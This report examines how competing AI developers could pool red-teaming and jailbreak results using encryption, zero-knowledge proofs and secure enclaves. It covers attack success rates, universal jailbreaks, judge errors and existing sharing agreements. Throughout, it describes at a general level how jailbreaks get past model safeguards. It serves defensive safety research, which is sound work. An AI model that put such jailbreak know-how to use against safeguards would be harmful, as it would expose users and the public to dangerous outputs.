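# Sharing AI safety test results between organisations with encryption and zero-knowledge proofs

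## What developers could share and why they hold it back

Encrypted sharing of AI safety test results is a proposed way for competing AI developers to combine what they learn from attacking their own models without showing one another the underlying data. Each developer encrypts its results, a server adds them up while they stay encrypted, and the members jointly decrypt only the total. Each submission includes a mathematical proof that it follows agreed rules. Engineers already use these components separately in other fields, but by December 2026 no group of AI developers had announced an exchange that combines them to share safety test results. The developers do have a set of contracts, and they have several reasons for keeping most results to themselves.

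### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and attack success rates

Red-teaming, a practice that comes from cybersecurity, means deliberately attacking a model to find ways of making it behave harmfully. *What is red teaming?*, an October 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which large AI developers cooperate on safety, describes four early cases using different methods. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4. Microsoft had more than 50 of its own specialists test Bing Chat in weekly rounds. Google DeepMind automated the process, using one language model to write test questions for the target model and a scoring model to pick out the failures, and found about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who used an interface without the monitoring that runs on its public products.

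A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which include the model's own training to refuse and separate classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from November 2026, requires a "reproducible" technique. Some techniques work only on a single narrow topic, while "universal" jailbreaks work across many kinds of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. If attackers can build universal jailbreaks from public techniques, several developers are probably facing much the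 same attacks, which is the main argument for pooling results.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful under a stated test procedure. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, publishes these rates for dozens of models. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, instead compares four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

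Developers' results are worth pooling, even though outsiders can already publish comparable figures, because developers have access that outsiders usually lack. Microsoft's first round of testing on GPT-4 used the raw model, without any of Microsoft's own mitigations, and Anthropic's experts also worked under conditions that no customer gets. Developers test models months before release, and afterwards they see the attacks that real users attempt. Outside groups such as FAR.AI also test some models before release, but only for one developer at a time.

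### Three levels of telemetry

Test telemetry means the records from safety testing: prompts, outputs, verdicts, and the counts that developers derive from them. The risk to a developer of sharing telemetry and the benefit to the recipient both depend mostly on how detailed it is.

| Level | What it contains | What another developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The full text of an attack that works | Run it on its own models, repair the weakness, train safeguards on it |
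| Test record | One entry per attempt: model version, attack type, output, verdict, date | See which versions an attack defeats, and when it appeared or stopped working |
| Totals | Attempts and successes for each attack type | Compare its own rate with the rest, notice that a type of attack is on the rise |

Anyone who has the records can calculate the totals, but nobody can reconstruct the records from the totals. Exploits and records are less distinct than they appear in the table, because a complete record includes the prompt, so a developer that shares the record also shares the exploit. To separate them, the developer has to remove the prompt or replace it with a fingerprint, a compact code derived from the prompt that lets others recognise similar prompts without seeing the text. The output may need the same treatment, because a model's answer to a successful attack can be the dangerous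 part.

Developers already publish some totals voluntarily, and each company decides what to include. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that most leading developers document their safety evaluations in public model reports. They compared three of the most detailed reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reporting standard called STREAM to see which details the developers include or omit.

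Developers have also considered who should see which test results. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divided results from biological testing among three audiences: the public, networks of trusted experts, and the developer alone. As a precaution, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. Encryption would add an option that the tiers leave out, letting a wide audience learn a total while each developer keeps its own figures private.

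### Sharing by contract

The benchmark for any encrypted exchange is the arrangement developers use now, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Membership is limited to firms that can show they are able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

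In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* outlines the three categories it covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, and members may share details of likely attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

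Members of the Frontier Model Forum share material in readable form and rely on legal promises to use it only in certain ways. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. For instance, a recipient may use a shared attack to strengthen its safeguards, design evaluations, or generate synthetic training data that closes a known gap. Once a recipient can read the material, its promise is the main thing preventing other uses.

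The agreement has had some effect. The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), reported that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories", security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare evaluation datasets and guidance on dual-use prompts, which could help either a defender or an attacker, and it planned a pilot with frontier companies outside its membership. So six competitors already share telemetry of the most sensitive kind and, as far as outsiders can tell, do so without any of the cryptography in this design. Members apparently share information for commercial reasons too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that three members were using the Forum to share information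 on rivals who extract results from their models in breach of the terms of service.

Much less is public about how the sharing works. The Forum refers to "legal and technical infrastructure" that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. In its announcements, it does not explain the technology or say how many jailbreaks members have shared, which firms supplied them, or how long a warning takes to reach the other members. In May 2026 the Forum wrote that the first year had brought concrete improvements at member firms, but it described none. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) judged the details of implementation and use "unclear", and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for public information on how much members use the channel. In September 2026 the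 Forum's *Publications* page listed no progress update after February's. The evidence that the agreement works therefore comes from the Forum, which runs it. This evidence is enough to believe that members have shared exploits, but not to estimate how many.

Companies outside the six have less information to work with. In August 2026, an NVIDIA-led alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). The Linux Foundation, which presented the plan, said that no broadly adopted framework for such sharing existed. SAFE was then a draft with an open call for proposals. Many independent researchers never report the flaws they find, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several,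 according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

### Why developers hold results back

The most serious reason developers hold results back is the risk of misuse. If a jailbreak leaks before the affected developers have fixed it, anyone who finds it can use it. Anthropic's draft severity scale from July 2026 adds up four scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The same jailbreak can therefore move up the scale merely because more people know about it, and every additional recipient could leak it. Sharing only totals carries little of this risk,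 because an attacker could learn at most which kind of attack is worth trying.

User privacy is a concern only for telemetry that comes from users. Attacks written by a developer's own staff contain no customer's words, but attacks found in live traffic come from users' conversations, which may include names, source code or medical details. The user may be a student or a security researcher whom a classifier flagged by mistake. Removing names does not always protect the user's identity, because the rest of the text can still reveal it.

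Developers also hold back test results to protect trade secrets. Test records can reveal that an unreleased model exists, what a company's classifiers block and allow, and which attacks its staff have not thought of. A good collection of successful attacks is also expensive to assemble and useful for training safeguards, so a firm that shares one lets a competitor benefit from its spending. The Forum's list of permitted uses keeps shared material out of ordinary product development, but a competitor's staff can still remember what they have read.

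Developers also hold back results to protect their reputations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside red-teaming. Acknowledging a universal jailbreak therefore damages a company's reputation, which gives it a motive to grade the finding as minor. Raw counts make the problem worse, since a company that searches harder will find more flaws and look less safe. Some firms also restrict what outsiders can disclose through the terms of their bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings. It is legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its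 model too, though Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this.

The last reason developers hold back is legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The Frontier Model Forum holds that sharing soon loses its value when firms fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or liability, and that they will hold back if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Antitrust and export-control law add uncertainty. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given by the Forum's director to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, calls for clearer guidance on both.

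Sharing only totals from the telemetry removes most of the danger of misuse, nearly all of the privacy problem and many of the trade secrets. A bad number attributed to a company could still cause embarrassment and legal risk, but encryption is good at hiding individual numbers. However, a developer may need to see the attack itself, not just the totals, to fix a weakness.

### Five developers and one total

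The rest of this report uses an invented example. Five developers, A to E, each try one type of attack on their own model 1,000 times and count the successes.

| Developer | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| B | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| C | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| D | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| E | 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% |
| All five | 5,000 | 125 | 2.5% |

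The aim is for everyone to learn the bottom row, while each developer's own row stays known only to that developer. D would learn that its rate is more than twice the pooled rate and have reason to investigate, without revealing its 55 to four competitors. C would learn that its rate is far below the rest, which might mean strong safeguards or a weak test. This assumes that all five ran the same test and reported honestly.

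Even the pooled rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, since variations on one trick tend to fail together, but a persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is still much higher than 2.5%.

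### Tools for hiding the parts of a sum

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that only a set number of them together reveal it. Suppose A wants three servers to hold its count of 12 without any of them knowing it. It picks two random numbers below 10,000, say 4,181 and 7,350, and chooses a third, 8,481, to bring the sum to 20,012. Everyone has agreed to keep only the last four digits of any sum, which leaves 0012. Each server gets one piece. Even two pieces together reveal nothing about the count, because they fit every possible count equally well. If all five developers do the same, each server can add up the five pieces it holds, and the three results combine to give the total, 125. This version needs all three pieces, but others need only, say, any three out of five, so that losing one piece does not destroy the value.

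Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted. Several schemes do this by carrying a number in an exponent, because multiplying powers adds their exponents, as in 2¹² × 2³⁰ = 2⁴². Bare powers of two would hide nothing, so a real scheme mixes each one with fresh randomness that only the key holder can remove. The aggregator, the server that combines the submissions, can then multiply five encrypted counts that it cannot read and get an encrypted total of 125. Anyone with the whole key could decrypt A's count as well as the total, so the members would divide the key by secret sharing and use threshold decryption, in which a set number of key holders must act together to decrypt anything.

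A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing it. On the day its tests end, B runs its count, 30, and a long random string through a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and posts the resulting short code. When B later reveals the count and the string, anyone can repeat the calculation and check the code. B cannot claim that its count was 20, because it has no feasible way to find another string that turns 20 into the same code. The string also keeps the count secret until B reveals it. If B had used the count alone, a rival could compute the code for every count from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

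A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The usual illustration involves a colour-blind person with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A friend says that they differ. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who saw no difference would have to guess, and would have less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After enough correct answers, she is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. D could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its encrypted count is between 0 and 1,000, so the others know it has not distorted the total with a number like 50,000 or a negative number. The proof would not show that D's count of 55 is accurate, because it would also work if D had made the number up.

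Secret sharing and encryption protect the counts only until the members publish a result. If E leaves the exchange and nothing else changes, the total drops from 125 to 104, and anyone can subtract to find that E's count was 21. Differential privacy guards against this by adding calibrated noise, so that the published figure barely depends on any one contribution and subtraction gives only an approximate answer. The amount of noise needed depends on what counts as a contribution. A few units of noise can mask a single attempt, but masking a developer's whole count, which could be anything from 0 to 1,000, takes enough noise to obscure a total of 125.

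## Choosing whom to trust: an intermediary, secure hardware or cryptography

Secret sharing, encryption and noise each protect a count against some parties but not others. Before the five developers choose among them, they have to decide what they want to learn and whom they distrust. For some purposes, a trusted intermediary or an outside tester will serve them better than cryptography.

### Three questions and the data they need

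To learn how common a weakness is, the members need only totals, so nobody has to see a prompt.

Members cannot tell from totals whether anyone else has seen a particular attack. D knows that 55 of its own attempts succeeded and can work out that the others had 70 successes between them, but not whether any of those 70 used the same trick as one of its own. To find out, the members have to compare individual attacks, either as full text or as fingerprints. This is useful because attacks often work on more than one model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that 15–50% of the attacks in a large public competition against AI agents also worked on other models. The US standards agency NIST analysed a competition with Gray Swan and found that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the same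 holds for the five developers, C's seven successes are worth more to D than D's 55 are to C. The member with the best safeguards would then gain the least from the exchange while contributing the most useful attacks, which is a problem if the exchange relies on goodwill.

To decide what to patch, a developer needs the exploit, or at least enough of it to reproduce the failure. Encryption can hide the exploit from everyone except that developer.

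### Who might pry or cheat

A curious member, which cryptographers call semi-honest, follows the rules but tries to work out the others' figures from what it receives. A malicious member breaks the rules, for instance by sending false figures or tampering with messages. Many protocols that are secure against semi-honest members don't protect against malicious ones. In the secret-sharing example, where only the last four digits of a sum count, B could submit pieces that add up to 9,950 instead of 30, which has the same effect as submitting minus 50. The published total would then be 45, a plausible figure, instead of 125.

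A proof that the count is in range would stop B, but D could still report 5 successes instead of 55. The total would then fall to 75 and the pooled rate to 1.5%. D could add the missing 50 back to learn the true total, while the other four would have only the wrong one. Companies with contracts and reputations to lose may cheat only where they are unlikely to be caught. Cryptographers call such a participant a covert adversary, and a design that makes cheating risky may be enough to deter it.

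Members can collude by pooling their counts. A, B, C and E had 70 successes between them, so they can subtract 70 from the published total of 125 and learn that D had 55. Encryption cannot prevent this, because they need only their own counts and the published total. A and B alone could learn only that the other three had 83 successes between them. An exchange with five members is therefore much more exposed to collusion than one with fifty.

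The aggregator may be dishonest, or a hacker or a court may get hold of what it stores. If submissions arrive unencrypted, a single compromise exposes all of them. If they arrive encrypted, a compromised aggregator could still leave some out, or send the key holders only one member's submission and claim it is the total. An outsider, such as a journalist who might want a company's bad results or a criminal who would want the exploits, sees only what the members publish and what the outsider can steal.

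### Protecting inputs, protecting outputs and verifying both

Privacy and honesty are separate problems, and each has two halves. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, separate them as follows:

- **Input privacy** lets someone process information without being able to read it. Encrypting the counts provides this.
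- **Output privacy** stops people from working backwards from the result to the inputs. Encryption does not help here, as the four colluding members show, but noise does.
- **Input verification** gives assurance about what goes in, such as who sent a count and whether it is in range.
- **Output verification** gives assurance about what was done with it, such as whether the aggregator really added all five counts.

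They add a fifth problem, flow governance, which is about who has the authority to change the rules. They also point out that privacy can conflict with verification. If all five counts were public, the others might notice that D's had dropped from 55 to 5 in a month and ask why. Hiding the counts removes this informal check, so an exchange that adds input privacy has to replace it.

### A trusted intermediary

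The members could give their records to an intermediary they all trust. The computing costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is in staff, security and legal agreements. An intermediary that can read all the records can answer all three questions, as well as questions nobody thought of in advance. It can also ask D for its logs when a number looks odd.

With an intermediary, one breach, one dishonest employee or one court order could expose every member's data at once. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, because an overseer knows even more than the other parties and could misuse that knowledge, so it needs oversight too.

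A government institute is an obvious candidate for the intermediary because some already examine several developers' safeguards closely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said his team at the UK AI Security Institute had worked on universal jailbreaks with most of the frontier labs. But a government institute would have to overcome firms' fear that sharing could lead to a report to a regulator.

### Outside testers who measure every model themselves

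Outside testers avoid the problem of dishonest submissions by running the tests themselves. For FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026, for example, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They then ran the attacks through the developers' public interfaces in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

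Running every attack on every harmful request would have taken too many resources, so the team tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed that round went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one area.

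| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These results are comparable because every model faced the same pool of attacks and the same judge. On 600 responses labelled by people, the judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. But its error rates were similar enough across models that Timm and colleagues do not think they affect the ranking. If five developers each used their own judge, differences between the judges could easily be larger than differences between the models.

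A later edition of the leaderboard could remove some of its limits. The team used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the model's replies. It tested chat responses, not agents that take actions, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Gray Swan's competitions fill part of this gap because human attackers adapt. In its November 2026 contest, Gray Swan counted 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, with success rates from 0.3% for the most robust model to 11.4% for the weakest. Its tracker also covers agents, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents.

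A tester that uses public interfaces also lacks the developers' early access and their view of live traffic, and it cannot find out which weaknesses a developer already knows about. Even invited testers have incomplete information. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May meeting on verifying AI development that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted for over 100 researchers and engineers. It notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and limited visibility into how developers build their models. Developers present outside assessment as an addition to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes it as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise "in appropriate contexts".

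Members also have to trust the tester. Gray Swan displays the logos of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic on the page where it sells its services, so it has commercial ties to companies it rates, although it publishes an independence policy. Testers also accumulate exploits. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Someone who broke into a tester's systems could steal working attacks on several companies' models, much as with an intermediary.

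### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that hides data from the machine's owner and can certify which code it ran. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. It also calculates a short identifier from the software inside and signs it with a key derived from a secret in the chip. Each developer checks the signature and confirms that the software is the program it approved, a step called attestation. The developer sends its data only after this check, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

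For the five developers, the program could add up their counts, or compare the full text of their attacks and report only the matches. An enclave can therefore do much of what a human intermediary does without anyone reading the data. However, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) stresses that an enclave supplies only low-level guarantees and that the parties still need a procedure for agreeing on what to run. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes such a procedure for safety benchmarks, in which the auditor and the developer load their material into an enclave, run the test, and publish a signed result in a public registry.

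#### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried such a procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the trial used a public model and public test data. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

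Each organisation ran a server that held its real asset and a made-up version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the made-up versions and submitted it with rules about who would receive the results. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, then sent the model and the questions to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. The results went only to the researcher who had started the run, and the enclave shut down.

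The design hid the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the institute and hid the questions from Anthropic. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the outside researcher could still see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. The participants did not have to trust Microsoft as the owner of the machine, but they relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the attestation.

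The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, of which moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. (Beers and Toner say only that the run took "under two hours".) So nearly all the time went on reaching agreement, even with two organisations, a tiny test and no secrets at risk. Five competitors with secrets to protect would need longer, though they could spread the effort by approving one program and running it every month.

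Trask and colleagues left several problems open. They could not yet hide a model's architecture. In a large cluster of enclaves, the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. Participants also wanted a simpler sign that the system was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser.

#### Real secrets in 2026

In August 2026 Google DeepMind took part in a test with assets that were actually confidential. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave in Google's own cloud. The prompts came from unreleased collections belonging to the benchmark organisation MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not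 see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. The article adds that the 2024 pilot had not reached this milestone. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement between the US agency and OpenMined on confidential evaluations.

These tests suggest a way to catch D's lie. If D ran its red-teaming inside an enclave, the count of 55 would come with a certificate showing which program produced it, and D could not change it to 5. But *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Adding counts or comparing attack texts takes far less computing, so an exchange could use enclaves to pool results long before its members could use them to test models.

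#### How enclaves fail

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that designed the chip, including how it handles the keys. The hardware also has flaws. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with access to the machine inserts a device between the memory and its socket to extract secrets. Fixing the underlying weakness requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that on one generation of AMD server processors, an attacker could extract a root secret with software alone. The attacker could then forge certificates and pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave, and the members would send it their data without noticing.

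Guarded data centres protect better against physical attacks, so the members would probably rent an enclave from a large cloud provider. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the three largest clouds, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Forum members setting up an exchange would have to find a neutral host or accept that one competitor has physical access to the machine.

An enclave could also house an AI intermediary. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a design in which an open-source language model inside an enclave carries out agreed commands on two parties' private data. Such a model could judge whether two differently worded attacks use the same trick, which simple programs do badly. Giving it test telemetry is risky, though, because the records are full of text written to manipulate language models.

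### Cryptography among the members

With cryptography, the members need no intermediary or special chip, but they have to trust the mathematics, the software and enough of one another. If any three of the five can decrypt together, three colluding members could open every submission, not just the total. If decryption needs all five, no smaller group can do this, but the others can't decrypt even the total if one member loses its key or leaves.

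The amount of computing and communication required depends on the question. Homomorphic encryption needs heavy computing even for fairly simple tasks, according to Bluemke and colleagues, while methods based on secret sharing need less computing but more messages between the parties. Neither the computing nor the messaging matters much for five counts. Comparing thousands of attacks is harder, and judging whether two attacks are variations on one idea is harder still. The members also have to choose their questions in advance, since nobody can browse the encrypted data for unexpected patterns.

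False inputs are the main weakness. Zero-knowledge proofs can enforce a format with little computation, but proving that D's model gave the outputs in its logs would mean proving every step of the model's calculation. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. A less demanding check is recomputation, in which someone with access to the model reruns a sample of the logged prompts and compares the outputs. This is also difficult, because the same model can give different outputs to the same prompt.

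The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) calls privacy technologies "not silver bullets" and suggests combining them to offset their limitations. Organisations exchanging test results can also combine them with arrangements that use no cryptography, choosing a different method for each question.

| Question | Data needed | Most suitable arrangement | Main weakness |
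|---|---|---|---|
| How common is a weakness in released models? | Results of one common test | Outside tester | Cannot see unreleased models or users' attacks |
| How common is it in members' own tests and live traffic? | Totals | Cryptography among the members | A member can submit a false but plausible count |
| Has anyone else seen this attack? | Fingerprints or attack texts | Secure enclave, or cryptographic matching of fingerprints | Hardware flaws for enclaves; missed variations for fingerprints |
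| What should be patched? | The exploit | Trusted intermediary, or direct sharing under contract | Anyone who can read the exploit can leak it |

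## Making test results comparable before pooling them

An aggregator that adds encrypted counts will get the correct sum even if the counts measure different things. Nobody could tell from the encrypted counts that one developer had tried each prompt once and another a hundred times, so the members have to agree on what to count before they run any tests.

### How one weakness can score 2% or 87%

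Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working on each try. A developer that tries every prompt once will report a success rate of about 2%. A developer that tries every prompt 100 times, and counts the prompt as a success if any try works, will report about 87% if the tries are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Both developers can correctly call their figure an attack success rate.

Suppose that all five developers have this weakness and test 1,000 prompts each. Three count single tries and submit about 20 successes each, while two count the best of 100 tries and submit about 867 each. The pooled rate is 1,794 successes out of 5,000, or 36%, although each model's rate is about 2% on single tries and 87% on the best of 100. If one of the developers using 100 tries switched to single tries, the pooled rate would fall to 19% without any model becoming safer.

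The members could not convert one kind of figure into the other afterwards. The 87% is correct only if every prompt has the same 2% chance of working on each try. If 2% of the prompts always worked and the rest never did, the success rate would be 2% with either one try or 100 tries per prompt. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and the members would need the results for each prompt to find out where.

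The attacker's skill can matter as much as the number of tries. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, 1.8% of random attack combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% of those the red-teamer chose, with the same judge.

Outside testers also use different measures. Gray Swan reports success rates, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports attack costs, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score in normal use and its score under attack. Each measure allows comparisons within one tester's results, but a percentage, a price and a drop in a score cannot be added together.

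### When a comparison of success rates is valid

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound for reasons like these. They compare red-teaming to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment, researchers use those rates to estimate what would happen to patients outside the trial. A red team's success rate similarly estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack will succeed.

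On this view, comparing two success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its underlying probability. To define these probabilities precisely, testers need to specify what counts as a success, which harmful requests they are sampling from, and what resources and information the attacker has.

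The main example in the paper is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The original study reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the settings the model uses to generate text, and 31% for an established method that adds a computer-generated string to the prompt. But the first method was tried 392 times on each prompt, with eight responses under each of 49 settings, while the second was tried only once. If each response to a prompt has even a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is about 98%.

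When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for single responses stayed at around 20% under all but the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random, because many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The team also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. Repetition can therefore account for much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power.

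The choice of requests can also make a rate meaningless. That earlier evaluation used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI providers' rules, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy allowed. Each permitted question a model answers raises its attack success rate without showing that the model is unsafe.

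Most of these examples involve models that are several years old, but the arithmetic applies equally to new ones. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that some red-teaming only aims to find out whether a weakness exists, and one success settles that, however many tries it took. The problem arises when someone turns the results into a rate and compares it with another rate. Testers often cannot correct the problems afterwards, they add, unless they have logged their experiments in great detail. An exchange that publishes only totals discards that detail, so it depends even more than an ordinary study on getting the procedure right in advance.

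### What an imperfect judge does to a small count

Even with the same prompts and the same number of tries, two developers can get different rates because of errors by the judge. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. On average, the measured rate is then:

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true success rate of 50%. A judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. For the first model, the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes. For the second, those figures are 76% and 16%. Using the same judge, even one with equal overall accuracy on both models, therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. In one published case,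 two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

When attacks rarely succeed, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real successes it detects. Suppose the five developers' 5,000 attempts really included 125 successes, and they had used a judge with the same error rates as FAR.AI's, which misclassified 23.6% of successes and 2.3% of failures. It would have detected about 96 of the successes and counted about 112 failures as successes, for a total of 208 and a pooled rate of 4.2% instead of 2.5%. On a model with no weakness, it would have reported about 23 successes in 1,000 attempts, more than developers A, C or E found.

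If the members know the error rates, they can estimate the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing by *t* − *f*. They can do this after decrypting the total, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on everyone's models. But when rates are this low, a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If the members thought *f* was 1.8% when it was really 2.3%, they would get a corrected rate of 3.2% instead of 2.5%. It would be safer for people to check every response that the judge flags, which here means about 208 responses out of 5,000. This removes the false alarms but not the missed successes. To estimate those, each developer would need people to label a sample of the responses that the judge marked as failures.

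### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

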